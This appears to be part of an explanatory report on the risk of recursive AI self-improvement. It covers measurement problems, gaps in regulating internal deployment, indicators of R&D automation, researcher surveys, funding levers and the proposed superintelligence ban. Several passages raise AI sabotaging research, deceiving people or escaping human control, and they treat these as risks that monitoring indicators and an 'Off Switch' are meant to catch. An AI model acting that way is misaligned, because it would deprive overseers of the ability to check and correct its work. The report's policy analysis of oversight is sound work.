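People who call the risk poorly understood can mean two things. Some mean that nobody knows enough about recursive self-improvement to predict how it will go. Testing that claim means looking at what researchers have measured, and the remedy is to measure more. Others mean that most people take the risk less seriously than the evidence warrants. To test this, one has to find out what people believe and compare it with the evidence, and the remedy is to inform them.

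The two claims are also in tension. If nobody understands the process, it is hard to say how seriously to take the danger, which could be smaller or larger than the warnings suggest.

### No agreed scale for intelligence

Models of an intelligence explosion mostly track efficiency because researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence. Ord explains that people disagree about what intelligence is. AI companies avoid the question by testing many separate abilities. But the AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. By his definition, a program that learns chess from a hundred games is more intelligent than one that needs a million to play equally well, even though a match between them would not reveal the difference.

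Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them. In chess's Elo ratings, every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on this scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. Both descriptions are correct, and Ord finds it unclear which is better.

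Whether AI progress is speeding up can depend on the scale used to measure it. METR's finding that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before is based largely on points on an index of benchmark scores. Another reasonable index might space the same models differently and show a different speedup. The choice of scale matters less for a singularity, because if a quantity reaches infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. But Ord doesn't expect a singularity.

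Some measures can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A system that fails 10% of its tasks attempts ten tasks per failure, on average. If it fails 1%, the figure is 100, and if it never fails, the figure is infinite, although accuracy has only risen from 90% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon works somewhat like this. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task METR uses, but it could still be uncreative or slow to learn from new examples.

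Ord shows that even with a perfect scale, nobody could confirm or rule out a singularity from growth over a limited period without assuming the shape of the whole curve, because faster growth later can make up for a slow stretch now. He treats strong returns as some evidence of an explosion, but would also want to know whether the returns are rising and how far companies can shorten the generation time.

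### Estimates without experiments

Efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence, but Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r and Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how well labour can replace compute both rely on historical records, in which several factors change at once. For example, OpenAI's staff, compute and software all grew between 2022 and 2025, so the records don't show what would have happened to the software if only the staff had grown.

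An experiment could separate these causes. A company might give some research teams ten times their usual compute, or ten times as many AI assistants, and compare their results with those of other teams. This would be expensive, and a result from one company over a few months might not apply to much stronger systems. But even a rough result would help, because existing estimates of how well labour replaces compute support opposite conclusions.

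Chan and colleagues ask only for figures on how companies divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists could use these figures to improve their estimates of r without any experiment, but only the companies have them.

### What regulators can see

Developers use their new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before anyone outside noticed. A model that only the developer's staff use doesn't generate the custom complaints, independent tests and press reports that a product on sale does. Such a model may also have fewer safeguards and more access, including the ability to launch training runs.

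*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules treat such models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do cover internal use. Every three months, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the summaries don't have to include the underlying test results, and neither law gives the state a way to check the summaries. Both laws also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively".

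Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it every day through February and connects it to new tools. By March the model could be much more capable. But the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, and it could judge each one too small.

The European Union's AI Act probably covers internal use as well, although its limits are untested. For a system that never leaves the company, regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's safety process. A proposed US federal law would let regulators request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but they would first have to know which company to ask. By comparison, nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

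The gap is therefore more in what developers must report than in whether the law mentions internal use. Chan and colleagues say existing rules either cover automated research inadequately or do not specify which indicators developers should report. A developer could comply with such rules without telling the government how much of its research is done by AI.

### Fourteen indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 possible indicators of how far AI research has been automated, partly because benchmarks are a poor guide to real research. Most benchmarks of AI research test programming, on tasks with clear goals. Real projects have vaguer goals, last longer and require people to coordinate. Test questions can also leak into training data, which inflates the scores. A rising score can suggest that full automation is getting closer, but it doesn't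 show how far away it is.

Several of the indicators concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap, since people would have more to check and less practice at it, but it could also narrow it. AI leaves detailed logs, a company can monitor it continuously, and researchers who have handed over routine work could spend the time on checking. Seven of the 14 indicators give an idea of what developers would have to collect:

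| Indicator | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could take over parts of research | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects |
| Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the work | Experts are expensive and vary in skill |
| Staged sabotage in a copy of the company's systems | How often monitoring catches it | The AI acts on instructions, so the test cannot show whether it would do this unprompted |
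| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast efficiency improves | Developers may have to train and test extra models |
| How researchers spend their time | How much time goes into oversight | Time-tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | How much the checking misses | Staff have to label and trace AI's output |
| Incidents in which AI subverted real research | Whether AI needs closer oversight | Developers need a definition and a way to detect incidents |

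No single indicator is reliable, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading them together. If a developer used AI in more high-stakes decisions while its staff found more defects in AI's work, the combination would be a serious warning. Other indicators are easy to measure but ambiguous. For example, a company can calculate compute's share of its research spending from its accounts, but a rising share might mean either that AI is replacing researchers or only that training runs have become more expensive.

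Some of the data are commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. This would avoid revealing companies' methods to their rivals, but outsiders would still depend on the government to interpret the figures well.

Someone would also have to decide how much automation is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticizes the proposed indicators for offering no clear limit. Defect counts lag because a defect is counted only after someone finds it. Staged sabotage tests whether monitoring systems raise an alarm, not whether the people in charge understand the research. Anthropic has published figures on its productivity and on AI's role in development, but neither it nor the other company discussed in the paper has proposed values at which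 such figures would trigger limits. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace comes closest, but the company plans to respond by improving security and monitoring.

The 14 indicators would also measure the extent of automation better than the strength of the feedback. A government that received all of them would know roughly how much research AI does, how closely people check it and how fast efficiency is rising, but it still couldn't be sure that the next doubling would come sooner than the last.

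### From the AAAI panel to the 2026 warning

Any evidence that people underrate the risk has to come from what they believe, and AI researchers' opinions have changed a lot since 2008. That year Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes the members as leading AI researchers, and AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 of them, including the two chairs. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, the panel's task was to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about AI.

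Selman later recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel generally felt the field needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside AI research, and members found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, Selman wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

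Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, another member of the panel, signed the September 2026 paper in which Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion possible and urge governments to prepare for one. They may not have changed their minds, because Selman described the general mood, which they may not have shared, and they could accept that an explosion is possible without expecting one. But in 2009 the warnings came from outsiders, and by 2026 the people giving them included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

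### What 25 researchers said

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two were at non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had 14 core questions. Participants described how they expected AI to speed up AI research, whether companies would release such systems, and how worried they were about this compared with other AI risks.

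Twenty of the 25 participants identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, participants said it would amplify other dangers, and in 17, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

But these researchers did not all expect an explosion. Sixteen raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 must have both raised such doubts and called the risk severe. Semafor reported that 23 of the 25 thought automation could lead to an intelligence explosion, which is somewhat stronger than the study's wording. According to Field and colleagues, all but two participants were comfortable discussing an explosion, or at least speculating about one, as if it would naturally follow from automated research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. People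 can speculate about an explosion, or accept that AI can improve itself, and still expect modest gains.

Company and university researchers differed most over how AI would reach that point. Those at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Every participant from a frontier developer reported regular discussions of the subject at work. But a doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about it, and another participant said that academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

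Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another fail, though some of them acknowledged that believers tend to join these companies. Sceptics added that companies answerable to investors have a reason to exaggerate. One professor observed that academics have incentives too, because their culture rewards criticism. The interviews suggest that people's views depend a good deal on where they work, but they can't show which group judges the evidence better.

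The interviews also cannot establish how common these views are. More than six in seven of the people invited did not take part. Ten participants were found through professional networks and recommendations, and seven through their publications on related subjects, which favours people who already think about the question. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the study's charts. The interviews took place just before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. They are decent evidence that researchers who know the subject take the risk seriously, but weak evidence of what others think.

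Participants also expected the process to become harder for outsiders to follow. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and four expected a public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on what governments did. Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, but they were split over fixed limits on self-improvement.

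### Is the risk over-sold?

Some critics think the risk is overstated. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. For self-improvement to run without people, an automatic signal has to replace human judgement wherever someone now decides whether a change is an improvement. Such signals exist in mathematics and programming, where models have improved quickly. Salvaggio accepts that these gains are real but denies that they imply progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need.

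His best evidence is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which experts rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents made poor use of feedback and did not start over when an approach had clearly failed. Fifteen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed drew a similar distinction between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to struggle more with the ideas.

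Salvaggio also expects a closed loop to run out of variety, because copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares this to a microphone picking up its own speaker until the sound becomes noise. Ord uses the same example for a signal that grows with each trip round a loop. The comparison is imperfect for AI research because experiments bring in new information, such as a training result that no copy of the model predicted. But this information helps the agents little if they ignore it, as they did in the experiment Salvaggio cites.

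The self-improvement loop may not need the kind of self that Salvaggio is looking for. In Drexler's account, a company's whole research process improves, including the people in it. This process can speed up while people supply the judgement that the models lack, as seems to have happened at Anthropic. Salvaggio's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run the process alone, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the process has sped up so far.

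He is also suspicious of the commercial setting. He calls the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom", and he notes that Anthropic removed METR's most useful evidence and was about to sell shares. The AAAI panel distrusted warnings because they came from outside the field, but critics now distrust them because they come from companies that stand to profit. The profit motive is a good reason to check the companies' claims, but it can't explain the whole change in opinion. Many of those who signed the September paper work at universities, and a company that warns of losing control over its product also invites regulation.

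### Which claim stands in December 2026?

The people in charge no longer seem to be ignoring the risk. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and warned that recursive self-improvement might be closer than many believe. President Trump had just signed an executive order setting up voluntary evaluations of frontier AI. Anthropic has since told investors that it has met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

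It is still reasonable to make the narrower complaint that the risk is neglected. Talking about a risk is different from preparing for it, and governments still require developers to tell them very little about automated research. University researchers may also give the subject less thought than it deserves, though the interviews that suggest this are over a year old. Field and colleagues did not ask the general public.

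The claim that nobody understands the process well is much stronger. METR's work at Anthropic reduced uncertainty about the current pace, but did little to reduce uncertainty about the feedback, which will determine whether the pace keeps rising. Estimates of r still fall on both sides of 1. This uncertainty doesn't favour either camp, because showing that the loop will fade would require the same missing data.

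Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. A government could require developers to report how they divide their research spending, and could have the figures within a year or so. Experiments on the value of extra compute would take longer, and researchers may never agree on a measure of intelligence. So anyone who wants to restrict funding until people understand the process better has to say which gaps must close first.

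## Who pays for general AI, and what would restrict the money?

Most of the money for general AI is private, and the largest technology companies pay for much of their spending out of revenue. Ending government grants or selling a pension fund's shares does not stop a company from spending its revenue. To restrict that spending, a government has to tax the revenue, limit what companies can buy with it, or ban work on general AI.

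### Where the money comes from

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, so the total is probably higher now. Only part of this spending pays for general AI, because the same data centres also run ordinary cloud services and narrow AI, and Amazon also builds warehouses.

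The figure includes a good deal of computing for other developers. An investor may put a dollar into Anthropic, which uses it to rent compute from Amazon, which spends it on chips. Anyone who adds up investment, rent and chip purchases counts the same dollar three times.

Developers also raise money by selling shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. A company receives cash when it sells new shares, but when one investor later sells those shares to another, the money goes to the investor who sold them.

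Start-ups get much smaller sums. Recursive Superintelligence, founded to build self-improving AI, has raised $650 million, which is less than 0.1% of what the four large companies planned to spend. Governments invest in start-ups too. The UK's sovereign AI fund, for example, has a stake in Ineffable Intelligence.

Public grants are small by comparison. Civilian agencies in the US have spent a few billion dollars a year on AI research, much of it on narrow systems. If governments gave $10 billion a year for general AI, which is a generous assumption, ending those grants would remove about 1.4% of the combined total of the grants and the four companies' planned spending. If only a tenth of the companies' spending served general AI, the share would be about 12%. Both figures leave out other private spending, so the real share would be lower. A cut in public grants could therefore end some university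 projects but would barely affect the frontier developers.

### Conditions on public money

A condition on a grant binds only those who accept the grant, but it separates general from narrow AI better than any other restriction. A funder can read each proposal, pay for a program that finds tumours in scans, and refuse to pay for a general system that designs its own successor. It can also fund the general system but require a person to approve each training run. The funder still has to judge borderline projects and check what researchers do with the money.

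A rule that cut all public money for AI could stop work that helps people understand the risk. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft US bill that would authorise $100 million a year, from 2027 to 2029, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This government body evaluates AI systems and would monitor AI progress. Its budget would count as federal spending on AI, but it doesn't pay anyone to build general AI.

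A sovereign fund could also refuse to buy shares in any company that is trying to build general AI. The company would then have to find private investors, which is easy only when they are keen. But a government that sells its stake loses any influence that came with it. If the UK wanted a say in how fast Ineffable Intelligence automates its research, it might do better to keep its shares and negotiate terms.

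### Investors who refuse or sell

Private investors can withhold their own money without a law, but they cannot stop others from investing. When a pension fund sells shares in a listed company, another investor buys them and the company has the same amount of cash as before. If enough investors sell, the share price falls, and the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. That hurts a developer that needs new money every year much more than one that funds itself from its profits.

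Refusing to buy newly issued shares has a more direct effect, because the company doesn't get the cash unless somebody else buys them. Investors therefore have the most influence over a young company such as Recursive Superintelligence, or over an established one when it needs another round of funding.

Investors can separate general from narrow AI more easily at some companies than at others. Recursive Superintelligence has one purpose, so it is simple to avoid. But Alphabet's shareholders fund advertising, maps, narrow scientific tools and general models together, and can't buy only the parts they approve of. If they want Alphabet to change one part of its business, they have to vote or bargain for it.

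### Taxes

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Beecher Local, *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies*, 2026). The government would receive shares instead of cash and put them in a fund that Sanders estimates would be worth $7 trillion. Critics told Beecher Local that the tax would drive AI companies abroad.

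The companies would keep their money, data centres and staff, while the existing shareholders would own half as much as before. New investors might pay less for shares because they feared a second tax, which could slow a developer that needed outside money. The government could also use its half to vote for limits on research if its shares carried votes.

But the fund might equally give the public a reason to want faster growth. Sanders hopes to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. For about 340 million people, that is at least $340 billion a year, or nearly 5% of the fund. A government that restricted AI development could reduce its citizens' payments.

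A tax on compute would instead raise the price of the research itself. If a 20% tax raised chip prices by the same proportion, a fixed budget would buy one sixth less computing. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, a company would make up that loss in about two months, so the tax would delay it by that long, plus whatever time it lost by running fewer experiments. A company with rising revenue could also pay the higher price. The tax would fall equally on narrow and general AI, because both use the same chips.

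### Data centres

Sanders has also proposed stopping the construction that most of the $725 billion pays for. His bill, S. 4214, dates from March 2026. According to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), it would immediately ban companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres. The ban would last until Congress passed laws on federal safety review, protection for workers and the environment, and approval by local communities.

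To stop companies from building elsewhere, the bill before the U.S. Congress would restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. It would also require the Energy Department to publish a detailed quarterly report on each AI data centre, and give the department power to inspect sites and demand records. Sanders's concerns went beyond runaway AI, and the bill also cites reported plans to replace at least 600,000 Amazon warehouse workers with robots.

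Local voters have also considered data centres in ballot measures. A local vote can stop or delay a particular site, but the developer can look for another town. Voters may also care more about electricity, water or noise than about what the computers do, so a vote against a data centre doesn't necessarily show opposition to general AI.

Limits on data centres apply to narrow AI as well as general AI, and they leave existing chips running. A moratorium on new data centres could therefore come too late to stop runaway self-improvement through software alone, though it could slow progress considerably if research depends on ever larger experiments.

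### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most sweeping US proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders wrote with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it in early September 2026. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later.

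The bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying artificial superintelligence in the US. It defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, went further. It defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that matches people at most intellectual work is general AI, so this wording would have banned general AI permanently. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* repeated the definition in early September. The sponsors had dropped "match" by 23 September.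 Their release of that date, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds people across most domains.

Even the narrower definition, as the sponsors summarise it, sets no margin by which an AI must outperform people, so an AI slightly better at most tasks would count. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that is far better. The sponsors also don't specify which people they mean. An AI could outperform the average adult at most intellectual tasks well before it outperformed specialists, and a court could reasonably start the ban at either point.

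#### The pause above 10^25 operations

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines by a training threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, or ten trillion trillion. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, one chip would take about 790 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 chips would take about a month. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the computing would cost about $14 million, which Recursive Superintelligence could pay many times over. Another bill in the U.S. Congress sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million on the same assumptions.

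A threshold like this separates large training runs from small ones, so it only roughly separates general AI from narrow AI. It would cover a very large model that only generated video, and it would miss a general model trained in a smaller run. Casar has stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs. Most narrow medical tools probably fall far below the threshold.

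If the threshold stayed fixed, increasingly capable systems would also fall below it. With software efficiency tripling every year, three years from now 10^25 operations would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. The head of the new department would therefore adjust the figure annually, and would have to lower it by two thirds each year to keep covering systems of the same ability. After three years, on the assumptions above, the threshold would be about $500,000 of computing, and the rules would cover many universities and small companies.

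According to The Standard's description of the House bill, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune (further train a finished model to adapt it) any system above the threshold during the pause, or deploy unreleased systems. They could apparently keep selling models already on the market. In that case, a developer would keep much of its revenue while saving the cost of its largest training runs.

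The pause would begin immediately and end when a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan reports that any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

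None of these conditions requires a better understanding of recursive self-improvement. An administration could end the pause within months by hiring quickly and writing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty. If a sponsor wanted the pause to last until researchers had measured the feedback in the self-improvement loop, they would have to write that condition into the bill.

#### How the bill treats self-improvement

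Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Roll Call reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which is much weaker than a ban.

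Both versions may miss today's loop, in which Claude helps people train a different model rather than editing itself. If "modify" means only self-editing, Anthropic could automate nearly all of its research and still comply with that clause.

In the release of 23 September, Casar also used broader language, saying the bill would halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". This is much closer to what happens inside the companies, but "instead of" would be hard to apply. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its research while people supervise. A regulator would have to decide whether Claude is working instead of people or for them, and at what share of the research that answer would change.

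A strict ban on systems that can deceive people might cover models already on sale, since deception is one of the failures that Chen and colleagues assigned their agents to correct. The bill's reach would depend heavily on how the department interpreted that wording.

#### Penalties and money

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says means the government would dissolve the company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business.

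The bill would restrict funding indirectly, by making one use of the money illegal and very risky. Few people would invest in a training run that nobody may carry out, and shareholders could lose everything if the government dissolved their company. Neither the sponsors' first summary nor their release of 23 September lists any measure on funding, such as withholding grants, taxing investment or stopping people from buying shares in a developer.

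Unless another clause stopped it, a company could still buy chips, hire researchers and test ideas on models below the threshold. The experimental stage of the loop needs very little compute; Karpathy's agent did it on a single computer. A one-year pause might therefore delay new frontier models much more than the discoveries that would go into them.

#### Its prospects

Neither bill had become law by early November. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the Senate bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress, though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors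 but told Roll Call that he wanted a more measured approach.

The Congress elected in November takes over on 3 January 2027. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by then lapse, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his. Before the elections, he and Casar said the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they won back both chambers. Yassamin Ansari, one of its original sponsors in the House, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". But President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

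### Governments pull in different directions

Trump's Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licences for releasing new models, though it includes national security measures, The Standard reports. The charter that Sanders and Casar want would be a mandatory licence. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that a June order from Trump set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with the government before release. In September he told the United Nations that his administration would encourage superintelligence, not rein it in.

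On 28 September a group of heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the office of Finland's president published. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed it as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies alone can't manage the risks of AI, and noted that world leaders had also called for an international institution to govern AI. The statement doesn't bind companies unless governments turn it into laws or a treaty.

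Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He thought the leaders should go further. He wants countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done", a demand he credits to Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief.

Brakel's demand addresses the concern about poor understanding more directly than the Sanders bill does, because his limit would last until research had answered the safety question. He doesn't say how anyone would decide that it had. He wants governments to spend more on technology to verify what AI hardware is doing, so that China and the US could each check whether the other was keeping to a future agreement. He doesn't ask them to cut funding.

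*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills against superintelligence in both the UK and the US. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Each law would bind developers only within its own country, so the Sanders bill would also direct the US to seek international agreements and use export controls.

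### Cutting the money or slowing the work

Only some of these proposals would withhold money from general AI, though people often discuss them all as ways to "defund" it. Others would let investors spend as much as they liked but restrict what developers did with the money.

| Lever | Whom it binds | Does it separate general from narrow AI? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant conditions | Researchers who accept the grant | Yes, project by project | Withholds money, or attaches limits to it |
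| Limits on public investment | State funds | Yes, if the company makes only one kind | Withholds money |
| Divestment | Investors who choose it | Only for specialised companies | Makes new money more expensive |
| Tax on AI shares | Owners of the largest AI companies | No | Transfers ownership |
| Tax on compute | Everyone who buys it | No | Makes the work more expensive |
| Data-centre moratorium | Companies that build large data centres | No | Slows the work by limiting new compute |
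| Pause above 10^25 operations | Developers of large models | Only roughly | Stops large training runs |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | Developers that use AI for AI research | Partly, by how they use it | Slows the loop itself |
| Ban on superintelligence | Everyone in the country | Yes, if regulators can measure it | Stops the work at a level of ability |

Measures that withhold money are the easiest to adopt, but they affect the smallest share of the funding. A foundation can change its grant conditions at its next board meeting, but that won't affect how much Amazon invests in AI. Nearly all the measures that would affect large companies require a law, and most of them restrict AI development itself rather than its funding.

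The choice also depends on which feedback loop is most dangerous. Limiting investment or construction could slow the hardware loops a good deal, but only a limit on the research itself would stop a frontier developer with steady sales from continuing the software loop.

Funders could combine the two approaches by attaching such limits to their money. An investor might pay in instalments, each conditional on the developer keeping people in charge of its research and staying below an agreed rate of improvement. Anthropic's buyers in November could in principle have asked for terms like these, although small shareholders rarely have bargaining power. The investor would also need to know how much of the research AI was doing and how fast the models were improving, but developers currently keep most of those figures private.

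## Does a poorly understood risk justify restricting the money?

People who want to restrict general AI before anyone understands the risk usually argue from precaution. Their reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Runaway self-improvement is possible.
2. Its worst outcome is irreversible.
3. People could not reliably see it coming, or stop it once it had begun.
4. Money makes it arrive sooner.
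5. Restricting the money would buy time to understand it.
6. So governments, donors and investors should restrict money for general AI until people understand the risk better.

The first premise is easy to meet, since the available estimates of r, the returns to research effort, don't rule out a runaway. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a much stronger claim in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks building general AI would very probably lead to a runaway, a great-power war, a loss of human control or some combination of these.

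The second premise holds if the worst outcome is human extinction. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider extinction likely if AI takes control while pursuing goals that conflict with human interests. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity formerly called the Singularity Institute. Aguirre gives more ordinary reasons why building a system may be irreversible. A company that has spent heavily on a system will want to use it, and nobody can take back copies once they have spread. He therefore opposes building powerful systems first and deciding afterwards whether they are safe.

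### Could people wait and see?

The case for restricting funding now depends mostly on the claim that people could not see runaway self-improvement coming or could not stop it. If they could do both, they could keep funding general AI, watch for warning signs, and restrict the funding later, when they had better evidence.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with general AI, explain how the warning signs could mislead. While people still do half the work of improving AI, its help can at most double the speed, which may look safe. But that limit rises steeply as people's share of the work shrinks. A hardware breakthrough could also end a long period of gradual progress, perhaps ten years, in which everyone had come to feel secure. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is consistent with either a sudden acceleration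 later or no such acceleration.

Aguirre doubts that people could stay in charge even if they noticed. He compares them to the head of a company where each employee does 100 days of work in one of the boss's working days. The boss could still give orders, but mostly about things that, for the employees, had happened long ago.

These reasons for doubt don't show that people would fail. METR detected the acceleration at Anthropic in eleven weeks with a very small team. If Ord is right that each round of improvement takes some minimum time, people would have at least that long between one system and the next. But METR depended on access that Anthropic chose to give, and it couldn't tell whether the acceleration would last. The premise is plausible today largely because outsiders see so little. Better monitoring would weaken both the premise and the case for restricting money.

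If governments had a reliable way to shut down dangerous AI projects, and people noticed the danger in time, they could stop a runaway without having cut the money years earlier. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical controls needed to shut down such projects anywhere in the world. They hope governments will then use it for a "Halt", a global moratorium on frontier AI that might last decades. For now, though, they mainly ask that people keep the option open.

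Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, have another reason not to wait. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the book's online supplement, points out that building a leading AI system now takes a huge number of specialised chips and a huge supply of electricity, so governments could enforce a ban without intruding on ordinary people. In ten years, if chips and algorithms keep improving, a consumer laptop might be enough, and a ban would have to reach into people's homes. This is a good argument for acting early on chips, but it works less well for algorithms, because stopping people from finding better ones means policing ideas, which is intrusive at any date.

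### Limits on money, compute and research

Money speeds up general AI by paying for chips, power and researchers. Aguirre compares the resources now going into AI to a dozen Manhattan Projects. But cutting funding would not necessarily cause a proportional delay. In Solomonoff's model, spending 99% less on AI made the explosion take less than five times as long.

Few advocates of restriction ask for funding cuts. The oldest proposals would stop the work itself, whoever paid for it. Sotala and Yampolskiy trace these proposals to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wanted people to declare war on machines. They also cite the computer scientist Bill Joy, who suggested in 2000 that people might have to relinquish parts of AI research, nanotechnology and genetics. Sotala and Yampolskiy reject relinquishment as unworkable but cautiously support regulation.

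Their survey does include one proposal to limit funding. Yampolskiy and a co-author wanted universities to set up boards like the ones that oversee medical research on people. If a board found that a project amounted to research on general AI, it could supervise the project, limit its funding or ban it, while encouraging work on safety. Companies that don't depend on grants could ignore such boards unless a law required them to comply. Richard Posner, an American judge, proposed such a law, under which a federal board would review dangerous research and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival.

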